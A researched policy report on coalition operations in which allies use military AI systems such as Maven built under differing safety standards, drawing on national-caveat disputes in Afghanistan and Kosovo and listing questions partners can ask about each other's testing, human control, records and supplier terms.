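# Operating safely alongside partners whose AI systems meet weaker safety standards

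## Why partners end up using AI built under different rules

A military coalition is a group of states whose armed forces carry out an operation together. Some coalitions form for a single war, while NATO, an alliance of 32 countries, keeps permanent headquarters and shared procedures. Coalition members have always brought different equipment, laws and habits, and they now also bring different AI systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks possible targets, translates messages or steers a weapon. A standards gap is a difference in how two partners test, review, supervise, record or limit an AI system. For example, one member may have tested its software for two years and another for two months. The partner with the looser standards may be a small ally, the strongest member of the coalition, or a company that sells software to all of them.

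Partners end up using AI built under different rules because states write their own policies on military AI. The German Marshall Fund (2026), an American think tank, describes the United States, Israel and Ukraine as using AI across military operations, including targeting, while America's European allies have mostly held back. The European Union has issued no explicit rules on military uses. The think tank argues that without at least a baseline standard for specific uses, allies will struggle with interoperability, the ability of their forces and systems to exchange information and act together.

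### Who commands a coalition force

Every force in a coalition has two chains of command. NATO's top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*, describes one that runs up to the alliance or coalition commander and another that runs back to the force's own government. National law and regulations determine what each force may do. When a country assigns a unit to NATO, it transfers only part of its authority over it. It usually delegates "operational command", the power to assign missions and redeploy units, or the narrower "operational control", the power to direct a unit to specific tasks that are usually limited by function, time or place. "Full command" exists only inside a national military, so no NATO or coalition commander holds it. Governments also attach national caveats, restrictions on what the coalition may do with their forces, bases or information.

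The strongest members reserve the same freedom. In *JP 3-16*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff tell American commanders to follow coalition doctrine that the United States has ratified, and to follow the rest only where it is consistent with American law, regulations and doctrine.

A unit joins a coalition with AI software that its own ministry chose, tested and approved. The coalition commander can move the unit or give it a different job, but the commander's delegated powers do not include ordering a government to retest the software.

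### Three kinds of military AI

"AI" is too broad a word for deciding any of this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues, with the military as its main example, that debates should be about particular kinds of system. Three kinds matter here.

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, to the people who decide. The best-known one is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles until its software recognises a radar and then dives on it. Countries differ over the authority threshold, the point at which their rules require a human decision before a system may act.

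Companies train general language models, the kind behind chatbots, on web text, books and code, and engineers can build these models into a decision-support system or a weapon. In Maven, they let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen. The Pentagon's version ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. NATO's version supports models from France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Two partners who both "use Maven" may therefore depend on different language models, with different faults.

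Public debate about military AI focuses mostly on autonomous weapons, but *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the research group IAPS, argues that neglecting decision-support software is a mistake. It attributes the light scrutiny to a presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. The paper rejects this presumption because the software narrows the options before a person sees them, and people under time pressure can hardly check its recommendations independently. If that is right, a partner's decision-support software deserves much the same suspicion as its autonomous weapons.

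### One strike through three countries' systems

The strike below is hypothetical, though most of its steps follow the workflow CSIS describes for Maven. Country A flies a surveillance drone, Country B runs the decision-support platform, and Country C flies the aircraft that drops the bomb.

| Step | What happens | Who relies on whose software |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A's drone films a road. A's software labels a truck as a rocket launcher, and an analyst in A confirms the label. | B receives the label and the coordinates without the full video, so B relies on A's detection software and on A's analyst. |
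| Combining | B's platform puts the launcher on a shared map beside radar tracks and intercepted signals. A language model summarises earlier reports about it. | C sees the map and the summary, so C relies on B's platform and language model as well as on A's detector. |
| Choosing a weapon | The platform ranks nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. C's aircraft comes first. | B relies on the position and fuel data that C's systems send. |
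| Disclosure | B's software works out which parts of the target file C may see and removes the rest. | C relies on that software to leave in anything that matters, such as a report of civilians nearby. |
| Approval | An officer in C approves the strike under C's law. | The officer relies on everything that A's and B's software has produced so far. |
| Attack | The bomb's guidance software compares the scene below with a stored image and corrects its aim. | A and B rely on C's software to hit the truck that they identified. |
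| Assessment | A's drone films the result, and A's software estimates the damage. | B and C rely on the estimate when they decide whether to strike again and when they record civilian harm. |

All three are contributing states, meaning states that supplied a sensor, data, software, a base, a platform or personnel for the action. The officer in C decides to attack but has not seen the original video and may know nothing about how A tested its detector. A and B also depend on C. If C's bomb could choose for itself among several trucks on the road, it would be an autonomous weapon system, and A and B would have helped to aim it even if their own rules forbade them to own one.

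Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a conference in 2026 that his team was working to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. The Air Force Materiel Command announced in January 2026 that American, Canadian and British forces had run joint experiments on AI for battle management. Coalitions have so far prepared mainly by agreeing on broad principles and technical standards for data. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* calls that insufficient, because the hard choices fall to commanders who receive the output of several nations' algorithms at once.

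### What a weaker standard can mean

A partner's standard can be weaker in at least four ways, and a partner may be weak in one and strict in the others.

Partner A may test its AI less. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned in an earlier report on decision support that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ significantly from their training data. If A tested its detector only in desert, nobody knows how often it mistakes a snow-covered farm vehicle for a launcher, and B can't find out from the label alone.

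A partner may have looser human control over its AI. Two governments can truthfully report that a human approved each strike, even if one gives an officer ten minutes and the chance to ask for the video, while the other gives twenty seconds and a list of forty targets. The same CSET report lists automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, among the risks, particularly under stress.

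A's records may leave out the software version, the original label and the analyst's name. Without those details, neither B nor C can establish after a mistaken strike whether the detector or the analyst was wrong.

Finally, the partner may permit more uses of AI. In the clearest recent case, the US military, the most powerful in NATO, wanted looser rules than its own supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. During contract talks, the Pentagon demanded wording that would allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, according to CSIS.

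A partner's standard can differ without being less safe. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an officer is under looser human control than one that waits, but in open sea, with seconds to react, waiting may get the crew killed and protect nobody. Three months of trials where a system will operate may reveal more than a year in a laboratory elsewhere. The length of a review is also a poor guide to its quality. NATO gave Maven full security clearance in a year, while clearance for US networks can take eighteen months, but those figures alone do not show which review was more thorough. It makes sense to call a partner's standard weaker when, in the setting where the two forces will work together, it allows errors or uses that one's own rules are meant to prevent.

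### Why partners connect their systems anyway

Working without shared software has its own dangers. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026), by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, describes incompatible networks, conflicting secrecy rules, staff who track national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", and language barriers that have contributed to near-fatal incidents. It examines four ways decision-support systems could help.

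The first is a common operating picture, a single map on which every partner sees the same forces and threats. The second is targeting, where the software brings together the information partners need for a joint decision. The third is foreign disclosure, the process of deciding which secrets a given ally may see. Maven has a tool for this that tracks requests, sends approved products to partner networks and includes a library of disclosure policy that staff can query through a language model. The last is real-time translation between people who would otherwise wait for an interpreter or guess at the meaning.

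NATO's purchase of Maven shows how strong the pull is. On 25 March 2025 the alliance's technology agency, NCIA, finished buying a version called Maven Smart System NATO for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from the stated requirement, which NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) ranks among the fastest procurements in NATO's history. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told Janes, a defence publisher, that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition and that forces in nine NATO countries were already using Maven. By 22 June 2026 the system had reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability.

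NATO hoped to solve an old problem of incompatible equipment and systems. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes how members have bought radios that cannot connect to each other and fuel nozzles that do not fit each other's tanks. Maven was originally meant to join up separate databases inside the American military. At an event covered in The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, counted five operational domains, three levels of command and five levels of secrecy, all multiplied by the number of militaries involved. He considers real-time decisions across all of these impossible without AI. At the same event, an adviser to Latvia's prime minister said modern technology can give a small state an advantage over a larger enemy.

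Allies also connect to Maven because US forces already use it. All US combatant commands use the system, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, about ten times the number CSIS estimates was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An ally that plans by hand will struggle to keep up with a partner working at that pace.

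These figures measure speed and staffing. Mande and Allen give none for error rates, and part of their account rests on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so the public case for Maven is much stronger on speed than on accuracy. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that AI might worsen existing obstacles to allied cooperation. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn are more hopeful about the technology, but they too find that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. They add a newer obstacle, a backlash in allied countries against dependence on American vendors.

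### Integrate, restrict or refuse

A government whose partner's AI meets weaker safety standards has three choices. It can integrate, connecting the partner's system to its own and acting on the output. It can restrict, connecting the system for some purposes but not others, for instance accepting its map but not its target recommendations. Or it can refuse, keeping the system out of its own operations.

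Poland has chosen to integrate. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the country had signed a contract for Maven, and *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) put the deal at $300 million over five years. Germany's armed forces do not use the software, according to *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026), despite Palantir's assurance that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's version. But a German general commands the Joint Warfare Centre, the NATO training headquarters in Norway that tested Maven in a major exercise in 2026, and NATO expects to extend the system to all the headquarters under Allied Command Operations. German officers in those headquarters will probably work from Maven's map whether or not Germany buys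 the software.

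## What national caveats did to earlier coalitions

Germany supplied one of the largest contingents to the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. It kept most of those troops in the quieter north, under some of the tightest national caveats in the coalition. Other governments also restricted how their troops could be used. The disputes that followed left the fullest record of allies working together under different national rules, although most of it concerns soldiers and very little concerns data or software.

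ISAF began in late 2001 with the job of securing Kabul. NATO took command in August 2003 and extended the force across the country in 2005 and 2006, so governments that had signed up for peacekeeping found their troops facing an insurgency.

### From the order to the phone call

Each contingent arrives with instructions from its government. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) gives typical examples: stay out of a certain area, fire only when fired upon, take no part in a certain type of operation. Each contingent also has an officer who holds the "red card", the power to tell the coalition commander that their country will not take part in an action. That officer checks each request against the instructions and, if they leave the matter open, either decides or telephones the capital.

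In early 2004 Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, a Canadian who led NATO's effort in Kabul, had to telephone Ottawa for approval before exposing Canadian troops to a higher degree of risk. Answers sometimes took 24 hours or more, and on a few occasions he had to look for another country's troops while he waited. Rick Hillier, the Canadian general who commanded all of ISAF in the same period, had little say over the Canadians in it. A Canadian colonel controlled them under strict caveats and often turned him down. Hillier took to calling them "CAN'T BATs", a play on CANBAT, NATO's shorthand for a Canadian battalion.

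Unlike a caveat, the red card also covers situations that nobody foresaw. Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of their 2014 book on Afghanistan, describes the most famous case. On 12 June 1999, at the end of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, Russian troops moved to take control of Pristina airport. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, ordered British troops to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson refused, telling Clark he would not start a third world war for him. Clark appealed unsuccessfully to the head of the British armed forces. Individual pilots usually have the same power to refuse, and in Libya in 2011 British crews broke off bombing missions because there were civilians in the area.

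Some restrictions were odder than a ban on leaving one's sector. Certain contingents in Afghanistan could not operate at night, in snow, or alongside particular partners. In Iraq after 2003, Japanese troops relied on the Dutch to guard their perimeter, and a Thai battalion could not leave its camp. A government can also restrict a mission through what it sends. The United States, the strongest member of NATO, did this in 1999, when the Clinton administration deployed Apache attack helicopters to Albania but kept them out of the fighting by imposing long training requirements and delaying the ground spotters they needed. NATO commanders thought the Apaches would be their most useful weapon against Serbian ground forces.

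*Coalition Warfare in Afghanistan* (Noetzel and Scheipers, 2007) describes a German caveat on sharing data. The German parliament required the government to ensure that reconnaissance data from its Tornado aircraft, which flew for ISAF, would not go to Operation Enduring Freedom, the separate American-led counterterrorism mission in Afghanistan. Many allies, including Germany, belonged to both missions, so the restriction depended on how a partner would use the data, not just on who the partner was.

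### Written, unwritten and "soft" caveats

Governments normally tell the coalition about their official restrictions but are less open about unofficial ones, which commanders may discover only when a unit refuses a request. Saideman and Auerswald suggest that the violence in the Kosovan town of Mitrovica in 2008 may have revealed unofficial restrictions that NATO had not known about. Officers also spoke of "soft" caveats, which deployed units impose on themselves because they expect a political backlash at home.

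More than one senior commander called the unstated restrictions "insidious" because they leave planners counting on troops who will not come. Planners can work around a declared caveat by giving the job to someone else, and NATO wrote its early plan for Afghanistan broadly enough for countries to opt in or out of particular missions. In 2005, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from member countries, called for fewer caveats of every kind. According to *National restrictions in multinational military operations* (Mello, 2019), the Assembly emphasized ending undeclared caveats so that planners could at least take the rest into account. Soft caveats are even harder to remove because there is no ministerial order to lift.

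### How many there were in Afghanistan

Saideman and Auerswald put the number of known restrictions at between 50 and 80, citing figures given in 2006 and 2008 by two generals at the top of NATO's command. Their own evidence comes from about 85 interviews with senior officials and officers, including two former ISAF commanders, a former prime minister and two former defence ministers. They used the interviews to compare Canada, France and Germany, three large contributors with different political systems, up to 2009. Most interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity, and Saideman and Auerswald checked claims against several sources where they could.

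*Fighting Against Allies*, Kingsley's (2014) doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, reports a much larger number of caveats, more than 200 between 2002 and 2012. Kingsley concluded that they constrained about a quarter of the force throughout that period, even as its total size changed. The thesis draws on the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011, which earlier researchers lacked. It relies less on interviews, listing five formal ones, three with New Zealand officers.

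The two totals are compatible because the generals were describing the caveats they knew of at one time, while Kingsley was adding up a decade of them. Neither total measures severity, since a ban on operating in snow counts the same as a ban on attacking the enemy. Kingsley's figure of a quarter is more useful to a commander because it describes troops, but it covers only known restrictions and so leaves out any unit that was quietly holding back.

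### The Kosovo riots of March 2004

Troops with national caveats faced a sudden emergency in Kosovo on 17 March 2004, when ethnic Albanian crowds began attacking Serbs, Roma and other minorities across the province after false reports that Serbs had drowned three Albanian children. Human Rights Watch's *Failure to Protect*, published that July, counts 33 major riots with an estimated 51,000 participants over two days. Nineteen people died, and rioters burned at least 550 homes and 27 churches and monasteries. International Crisis Group's *Collapse in Kosovo* (2004) gives a higher figure of more than 700 homes damaged or destroyed, and reports about 4,500 people displaced.

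The NATO-led Kosovo Force (KFOR) had 18,500 troops, but only about 6,000 had combat-related jobs. According to Human Rights Watch's *Background* chapter, almost every contributing country had placed caveats on its contingent. Some limited the use of deadly force, some confined troops to one sector, and some required approval from home for certain activities. KFOR's commander had little power to override these caveats. A KFOR spokesman told Human Rights Watch that the commander could give the commanders of the four multinational brigades guidance but not orders.

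By September 2004 NATO countries had dropped half of their Kosovo caveats, and the news site OODA Loop (2004) reported that troops were freer to move across the whole province and control crowds. This implies that in March the caveats had kept some contingents from readily reinforcing a neighbouring sector or confronting a mob.

Caveats don't explain everything that went wrong, though. Rioters burned all 137 Serb homes in the village of Svinjare, a few hundred metres from the main French base, after walking past the base on their way. In Prizren, German troops did not deploy despite calls for help from the UN police. Both places were in the troops' own brigade areas, so a ban on leaving their sector cannot be the reason. The reason might be a limit on the use of force or a wait for permission from Paris or Berlin, but Human Rights Watch did not have access to the orders and deployment requests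 that would show it.

The organisation also lists causes that have nothing to do with caveats. The riots took KFOR by surprise, there were too few troops, and most of them had little or no riot training. A specialised British riot unit that reached the town of Kosovo Polje on the second day achieved more than much larger numbers of ordinary soldiers. The International Crisis Group's recommendations to NATO included riot training, riot equipment and better border security, but not lifting caveats. Even if every caveat had been lifted in February 2004, thousands of soldiers would still have had little or no riot training.

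### Why governments impose them

Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, NATO's secretary general in 2004 and a former member of the Dutch parliament, blamed parliaments for national caveats. He said many countries have to get a deployment through a demanding parliamentary procedure, during which members sometimes add caveats.

Saideman and Auerswald offer a broader version of this explanation. In a coalition government, several parties must agree before troops can leave, and the least enthusiastic one can demand conditions. These conditions tend to last because changing them means reopening the bargain. When a president or the leader of a single-party government decides alone, restrictions depend on that person. Saideman and Auerswald distinguish leaders who care most about the result of a mission from those who care most about how their soldiers behave, and they trace the difference to the leaders' earlier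 experience.

Canada's limits on its troops in Afghanistan depended heavily on who led its armed forces. General Ray Henault, who led them until 2005, gave officers there little discretion. He had been influenced by the Somalia scandal of the 1990s, which ended several careers after Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death. Hillier, his successor, had spent years frustrated by tight rules in the Balkans and then in Kabul. By 2006 the Canadian commander in Afghanistan had written permission to conduct operations as he saw fit and to inform his superiors in advance when possible. France changed just as quickly. Its conventional troops stayed in Kabul under Jacques Chirac but moved into the more dangerous east after Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007.

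Germany changed slowly because its parliament, the Bundestag, had to approve each deployment and renew it every year. The defence ministry tried to anticipate what members would accept. The remark it added to NATO's rules forbade German troops to use lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent, so they could not fire on retreating fighters.

There are at least three rival explanations for why a government restricts its troops: the war is unpopular, the government feels little threat from the enemy, or the national culture makes it wary of force. Some of Saideman and Auerswald's figures count against the first two.

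| Country | Who decides | Average public support for the mission, 2006–08 | Deaths at home from terrorism linked to Afghanistan or Pakistan, 2001–09 | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Single-party government from 2002 | 18% | 53 | Tight |
| Poland | President and prime minister | 21% | 0 | Loose |
| Spain | Single-party government | 32% | 191 | Tight |
| United Kingdom | Single-party government | 35% | 56 | Loose |
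| Germany | Coalition | 38% | 0 | Tight |
| Denmark | Coalition | 48% (separate poll, 2009) | 0 | Loose |
| United States | President | 57% | About 3,000 | Loose |

The mission was almost as unpopular in Poland as in Turkey, yet Polish troops had few restrictions. Spain restricted its troops tightly even though it had suffered the Madrid bombings. Culture is a better explanation for Germany, where the memory of the Second World War affects every political party, but it cannot easily explain why the Canadian army changed its habits within a year or so.

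The institutional explanation doesn't fully fit the table either. Denmark had a coalition government and loose rules. Saideman and Auerswald examined 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan and placed eight in the coalition-government group, seven of which imposed significant caveats. One of the seven is Turkey, which had a single-party government from 2002, before NATO took over ISAF. If Turkey moves to the other group, three of the seven remaining coalition governments had tight restrictions, as did three of the nine other countries. The theory then seems to predict loose rules better than tight ones. Denmark is the only one of the seven that had loose rules, while five of the other nine had them either throughout or by 2009.

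Evidence from sixteen countries in one war is not conclusive. Mello describes a later comparison by Frost-Nielsen of the Danish, Dutch and Norwegian contributions to NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. Frost-Nielsen concluded that domestic politics helps explain whether a government imposes caveats, and that outside pressure accounts for which kind it chooses. *Comparing Caveats* advises anyone dealing with a restricted partner to find out who in that partner's country could change the restriction before asking for the change. This advice holds up well enough without the full theory. A single leader may be able to grant a request within a week, but if the change needs a parliamentary vote, asking for it may only embarrass the partner's government.

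### Did caveats damage the mission?

National caveats left allies without help. In the spring of 2006 a crowd attacked a small Norwegian-led team in Meymana, in northwestern Afghanistan. ISAF's command could not send the nearest forces, mainly German, because their governments did not let them leave their areas. British troops, then moving into the far south, eventually sent a relief force. *NATO at War* quotes a senior American general as saying, "It was a near thing." That September, Canadian troops leading Operation Medusa, an offensive in Kandahar province, met Taliban fighters in prepared positions and asked at least four allies for relief. According to Noetzel and Scheipers, the allies replied that legal restrictions prevented them from coming.

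Other effects were less dramatic. NATO countries attached small teams of mentors to Afghan army battalions to help with planning and call in air support. When a battalion with German mentors went to fight outside the north, the Germans stayed behind. French mentors could travel with their battalions after a call to Paris. But after a mass prison break in 2008, one French team and its battalion arrived about 24 hours late. Canadian officers said the delay hurt an important operation.

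Resentment also grew. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers in action from a contingent of about 2,800, while Germany had lost 29 from one of about 4,200. Officers called the more restricted contingents "ration-consumers". Canada seems to have gained more influence over the mission than Germany did, despite sending fewer troops.

Kingsley goes much further and concludes that caveats delayed the mission's objectives, helped the insurgents and made the whole campaign less effective. Kingsley ends the thesis by calling caveats potential guarantors of failure in any multinational operation that has them. The evidence for particular refusals does not support conclusions this broad.

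Interviews can establish that a commander asked for troops and did not get them, especially when several people remember it the same way, but they also reflect the interviewees' grievances. More than 50 of Saideman and Auerswald's roughly 85 interviewees were Canadian, American or British, and by 2009 all three countries had loose rules and complained about other countries' rules. German and allied officials also disagreed on the central point of whether NATO commanders had ever asked German troops to come to an ally's aid. The Germans said they had not, and allied officials said they had. Many governments classify their rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot easily check these accounts.

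American diplomats wrote the cables for their own government at the time, so the cables are good evidence of which restrictions existed and who objected to them. But Washington was pressing its allies to drop caveats, so its diplomats had reason to notice the harm. No cable or interview can show how the war would have gone with the same troops and no restrictions.

There were many other reasons for failure. Noetzel and Scheipers put most of the blame on the lack of a common strategy. Two missions with separate chains of command operated in one country, allies disagreed about whether to destroy poppy fields, and the Taliban had bases in Pakistan that the coalition could not attack. The coalition also had too few soldiers and helicopters. Comparing regions doesn't separate the effects of caveats from these other problems, because the most restricted troops tended to serve where there was less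 fighting. If the north was calm, cautious methods may have worked there, or governments that preferred such methods may have chosen the north because it was already calm.

Noetzel and Scheipers argue that caveats also contributed to a shortage of ground troops, and that commanders responded by turning more often to air power, which was safer for their own side but more likely to kill civilians. Caveats that protected one country's soldiers could therefore put Afghans in more danger, which the governments that imposed them probably did not intend.

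The benefits are even harder to measure. Nobody has counted the deaths caveats prevented, because an operation that never took place leaves little evidence. Germany eased some of its limits on offensive operations in April 2009, without telling the parliamentary defence committee. On 4 September an airstrike near Kunduz killed more than a hundred civilians, and Germany faced criticism at home and abroad. Saideman and Auerswald think the looser rules probably ended in practice after that. The episode does not prove that the old rules would have prevented the strike, but it is a reminder that caveats can do good by stopping operations, which is what critics usually complain about.

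### Would the restricted troops have come without them?

Defenders of caveats reply that the alternative to restricted troops was often no troops. Mello treats this as a reasonable argument and gives examples from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Germany sent Tornados armed with missiles against Serbian air defences, and Norway sent F-16 fighters but ruled out attacks on ground targets. In both cases, legal or political limits at home kept the government from taking a full part in the bombing, and the restriction let it contribute anyway.

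Saideman (2009) argued in a policy brief that caveats reflected profound differences among NATO countries over the use of force. He thought the alliance was therefore unlikely to agree on missions outside its own territory in the near to medium term. NATO went to war in Libya less than two years later, and some members attached caveats again. These restrictions let governments act together despite their real differences.

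The argument that caveats made participation possible is strongest where a constitution or a parliament could have stopped the deployment, as in Germany. It is weaker for Canada and France, which loosened their rules and stayed for years afterwards, so the earlier restrictions cannot have been a condition of their taking part. Those restrictions were closer to one leader's preference, and allies were right to keep pressing for changes. Even a government that has agreed to fight can lose support at home, as the Dutch government did when it fell in 2010 over whether to stay in Afghanistan at all.

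### What carries over to AI

The lesson about undeclared restrictions applies almost unchanged to AI systems. A partner may have told its analysts not to pass on certain detections, or its supplier may have set a language model to refuse certain requests. If nobody tells the other partners, they will assume that a gap on the shared map means an empty road. Soft caveats probably have an equivalent too, when officers who distrust an ally's software ignore its recommendations without reporting it. A partner should ask about both before an operation, and should ask the people who use the system as well as the ministry that bought it.

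How easily a restriction on AI can be changed will also depend on its source. A minister can change a ministry's policy quickly, but a rule that holds a governing coalition together may last until the next election, and a supplier's terms of use may be outside the control of any minister or newly elected government. A country that refuses a partner's targeting software should also consider what its commanders will use instead, given what happened when ISAF ran short of ground troops.

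The Tornado caveat is the closest precedent for software. Germany could withhold a set of photographs from one mission. But once a decision-support system has combined a German image with other countries' radar tracks to recommend a target, it is much harder to say which part of the recommendation is German and who may act on it. Governments can try to attach machine-readable restrictions to their data, or they can stop sharing it altogether, as some have done with intelligence.

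Most caveats also addressed a different problem from a partner's weaker AI. They limited what a country's own soldiers would do, and a government could visibly comply by keeping its troops in camp. But the officer in Country C who approves the strike on the truck may follow every national rule and still act on a wrong label from Country A's detector. Restricting C's own forces does not correct the label. C would need a rule about which labels its officers may rely on, and ISAF's caveats offer little guidance on how to write one.

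Most of all, the system depended on time. Ottawa could take a day to answer. US forces using Maven opened the 2026 war with Iran at a pace of more than one target every minute and a half. At that speed nobody can telephone a capital about each target, and a red-card holder has seconds to notice that something is wrong. Governments can decide more in advance, as Canada did when it gave its commanders standing permission in 2006, but standing permission covers only what a government has foreseen. Jackson could refuse at Pristina because he received an order from a person he could argue with, while the runways were still open. If a shared map wrongly shows a rocket launcher, C's officer sees it as a fact, and it may never occur to anyone to use the red card.

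## Finding out how a partner's standards differ from yours

The officer in Country C has reason to doubt the rocket launcher on the shared map only if somebody in C asked, well before the operation, how A tested its detector and what the detector tends to get wrong. Comparing standards mostly means asking such questions early and writing down the answers. The comparison has to cover each system separately, because a country may hold its missiles to a strict standard and its mapping software to hardly any.

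### List the systems first

The list should include everything that affects the shared operation, even software that nobody thinks of as a weapon. The list for the strike on the truck would have at least six entries: A's detector, B's platform, the language model inside the platform, B's disclosure software, the guidance software in C's bomb, and the software A uses to estimate damage. Each entry needs an owner, a supplier, a version number and a note of who receives the output.

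Without a list, two governments can easily misunderstand each other. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. If A, B and C all followed it exactly, it would cover C's bomb and probably nothing else on the list. A partner could truthfully tell C "we comply with 3000.09", and C would still know nothing about the detector that labelled the truck. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should bring software that selects targets and directs force under the directive by counting it as a weapon system in its own right.

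A government should answer the questions below about its own systems before asking a partner to answer them. It needs both sets of answers to compare standards, and the partner is likely to ask the same questions in return. Some of the answers will be uncomfortable. For example, a ministry that bought its software abroad may discover that it doesn't know who can change that software.

### Seven questions for each system

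| Question | What would answer it | What a vague answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Has a lawyer reviewed this system for the use we plan? | The date and conclusion of the review, any conditions, and the version and use it covered | "All our systems comply with international law": perhaps nobody reviewed this one, because the partner does not class it as a weapon |
| Where did you test it, and how often was it wrong? | A test report giving terrain, weather, types of target, false alarms and misses | "Over 95% accurate": the figure may come from the supplier, or from easy conditions |
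| What may it do before a person has to decide? | The written rule for this system, and a demonstration of the approval screen at the pace of a real operation | "There is always a human in the loop": the human may have seconds, and little to look at |
| What do you record? | A complete record from a recent exercise, with the software version, the original detection and the name of whoever approved it | "Everything is logged": the logs may sit with the supplier, or last a week |
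| Who can change the model? | A list of people and companies able to alter it, the last few changes, and the rule on retesting | "The supplier keeps it up to date": the version in use may not be the one that passed the tests |
| What do the supplier's terms forbid? | The contract clause or usage policy, including any right to suspend service | "That is commercially confidential": the partner's own operators may not know either |
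| Which network is it cleared for? | The accreditation decision, with its date, version and conditions | "It's accredited": possibly for a different network or an older version |

Accreditation is a formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a given network, so it does not show whether a detector can tell a tractor from a launcher.

A vague answer is a reason to ask again, since the details may be secret or the official may not know them. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) describes the adoption of military AI across NATO's European members as uneven, so some partners will have few documents because they have had few systems. C can ask who does know the details, and what clearance or agreement it would need to hear them. A partner that cannot name anyone probably has no answer. "We have never tested it in snow" is a much more useful reply than "we tested it thoroughly", because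 C can plan around it. The comparison should record "no" and "unknown" separately and date every entry.

Straight answers about the authority threshold are the hardest to get, partly because countries use the same words differently. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and the world. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that NATO has standardised its machines without settling the authority under which they act, and that each state should declare its threshold before a shared system enters service.

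Partners can learn more about how their standards differ by discussing a specific case than by exchanging definitions. Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up to look for cover. The American wording does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks, or over what area and for how long. Two partners who both call their drones semi-autonomous may give opposite answers, and they should find that out before they operate together.

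An ally can draw follow-up questions about a partner's records from a draft American law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would make the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Operators would need a way to step in or stop the system, and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central file of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the text, but an ally can ask any partner about these requirements whether or not they become law. The central file is the most useful item to ask about, since a partner that has one has been looking for its own mistakes.

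### Why shared principles do not settle it

NATO's members have agreed on six principles for military AI, which NATO published in its first AI strategy in 2021, but officials may still need to ask the questions. The table compares the principles with the American directive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains it.

| NATO principle | What the allies promised | What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon |
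|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To develop and use AI in line with national and international law, as applicable | People must determine that its use fits the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", and clear human responsibility | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that is appropriately understandable, with review methods, sources and procedures | Controls that trained operators can readily understand |
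| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing across the system's life | Tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after changes |
| Governability | The ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off | If it cannot stay within its limits of time and area, it must break off or ask the operator |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias | Consistency with the Pentagon's separate ethical principles for AI |

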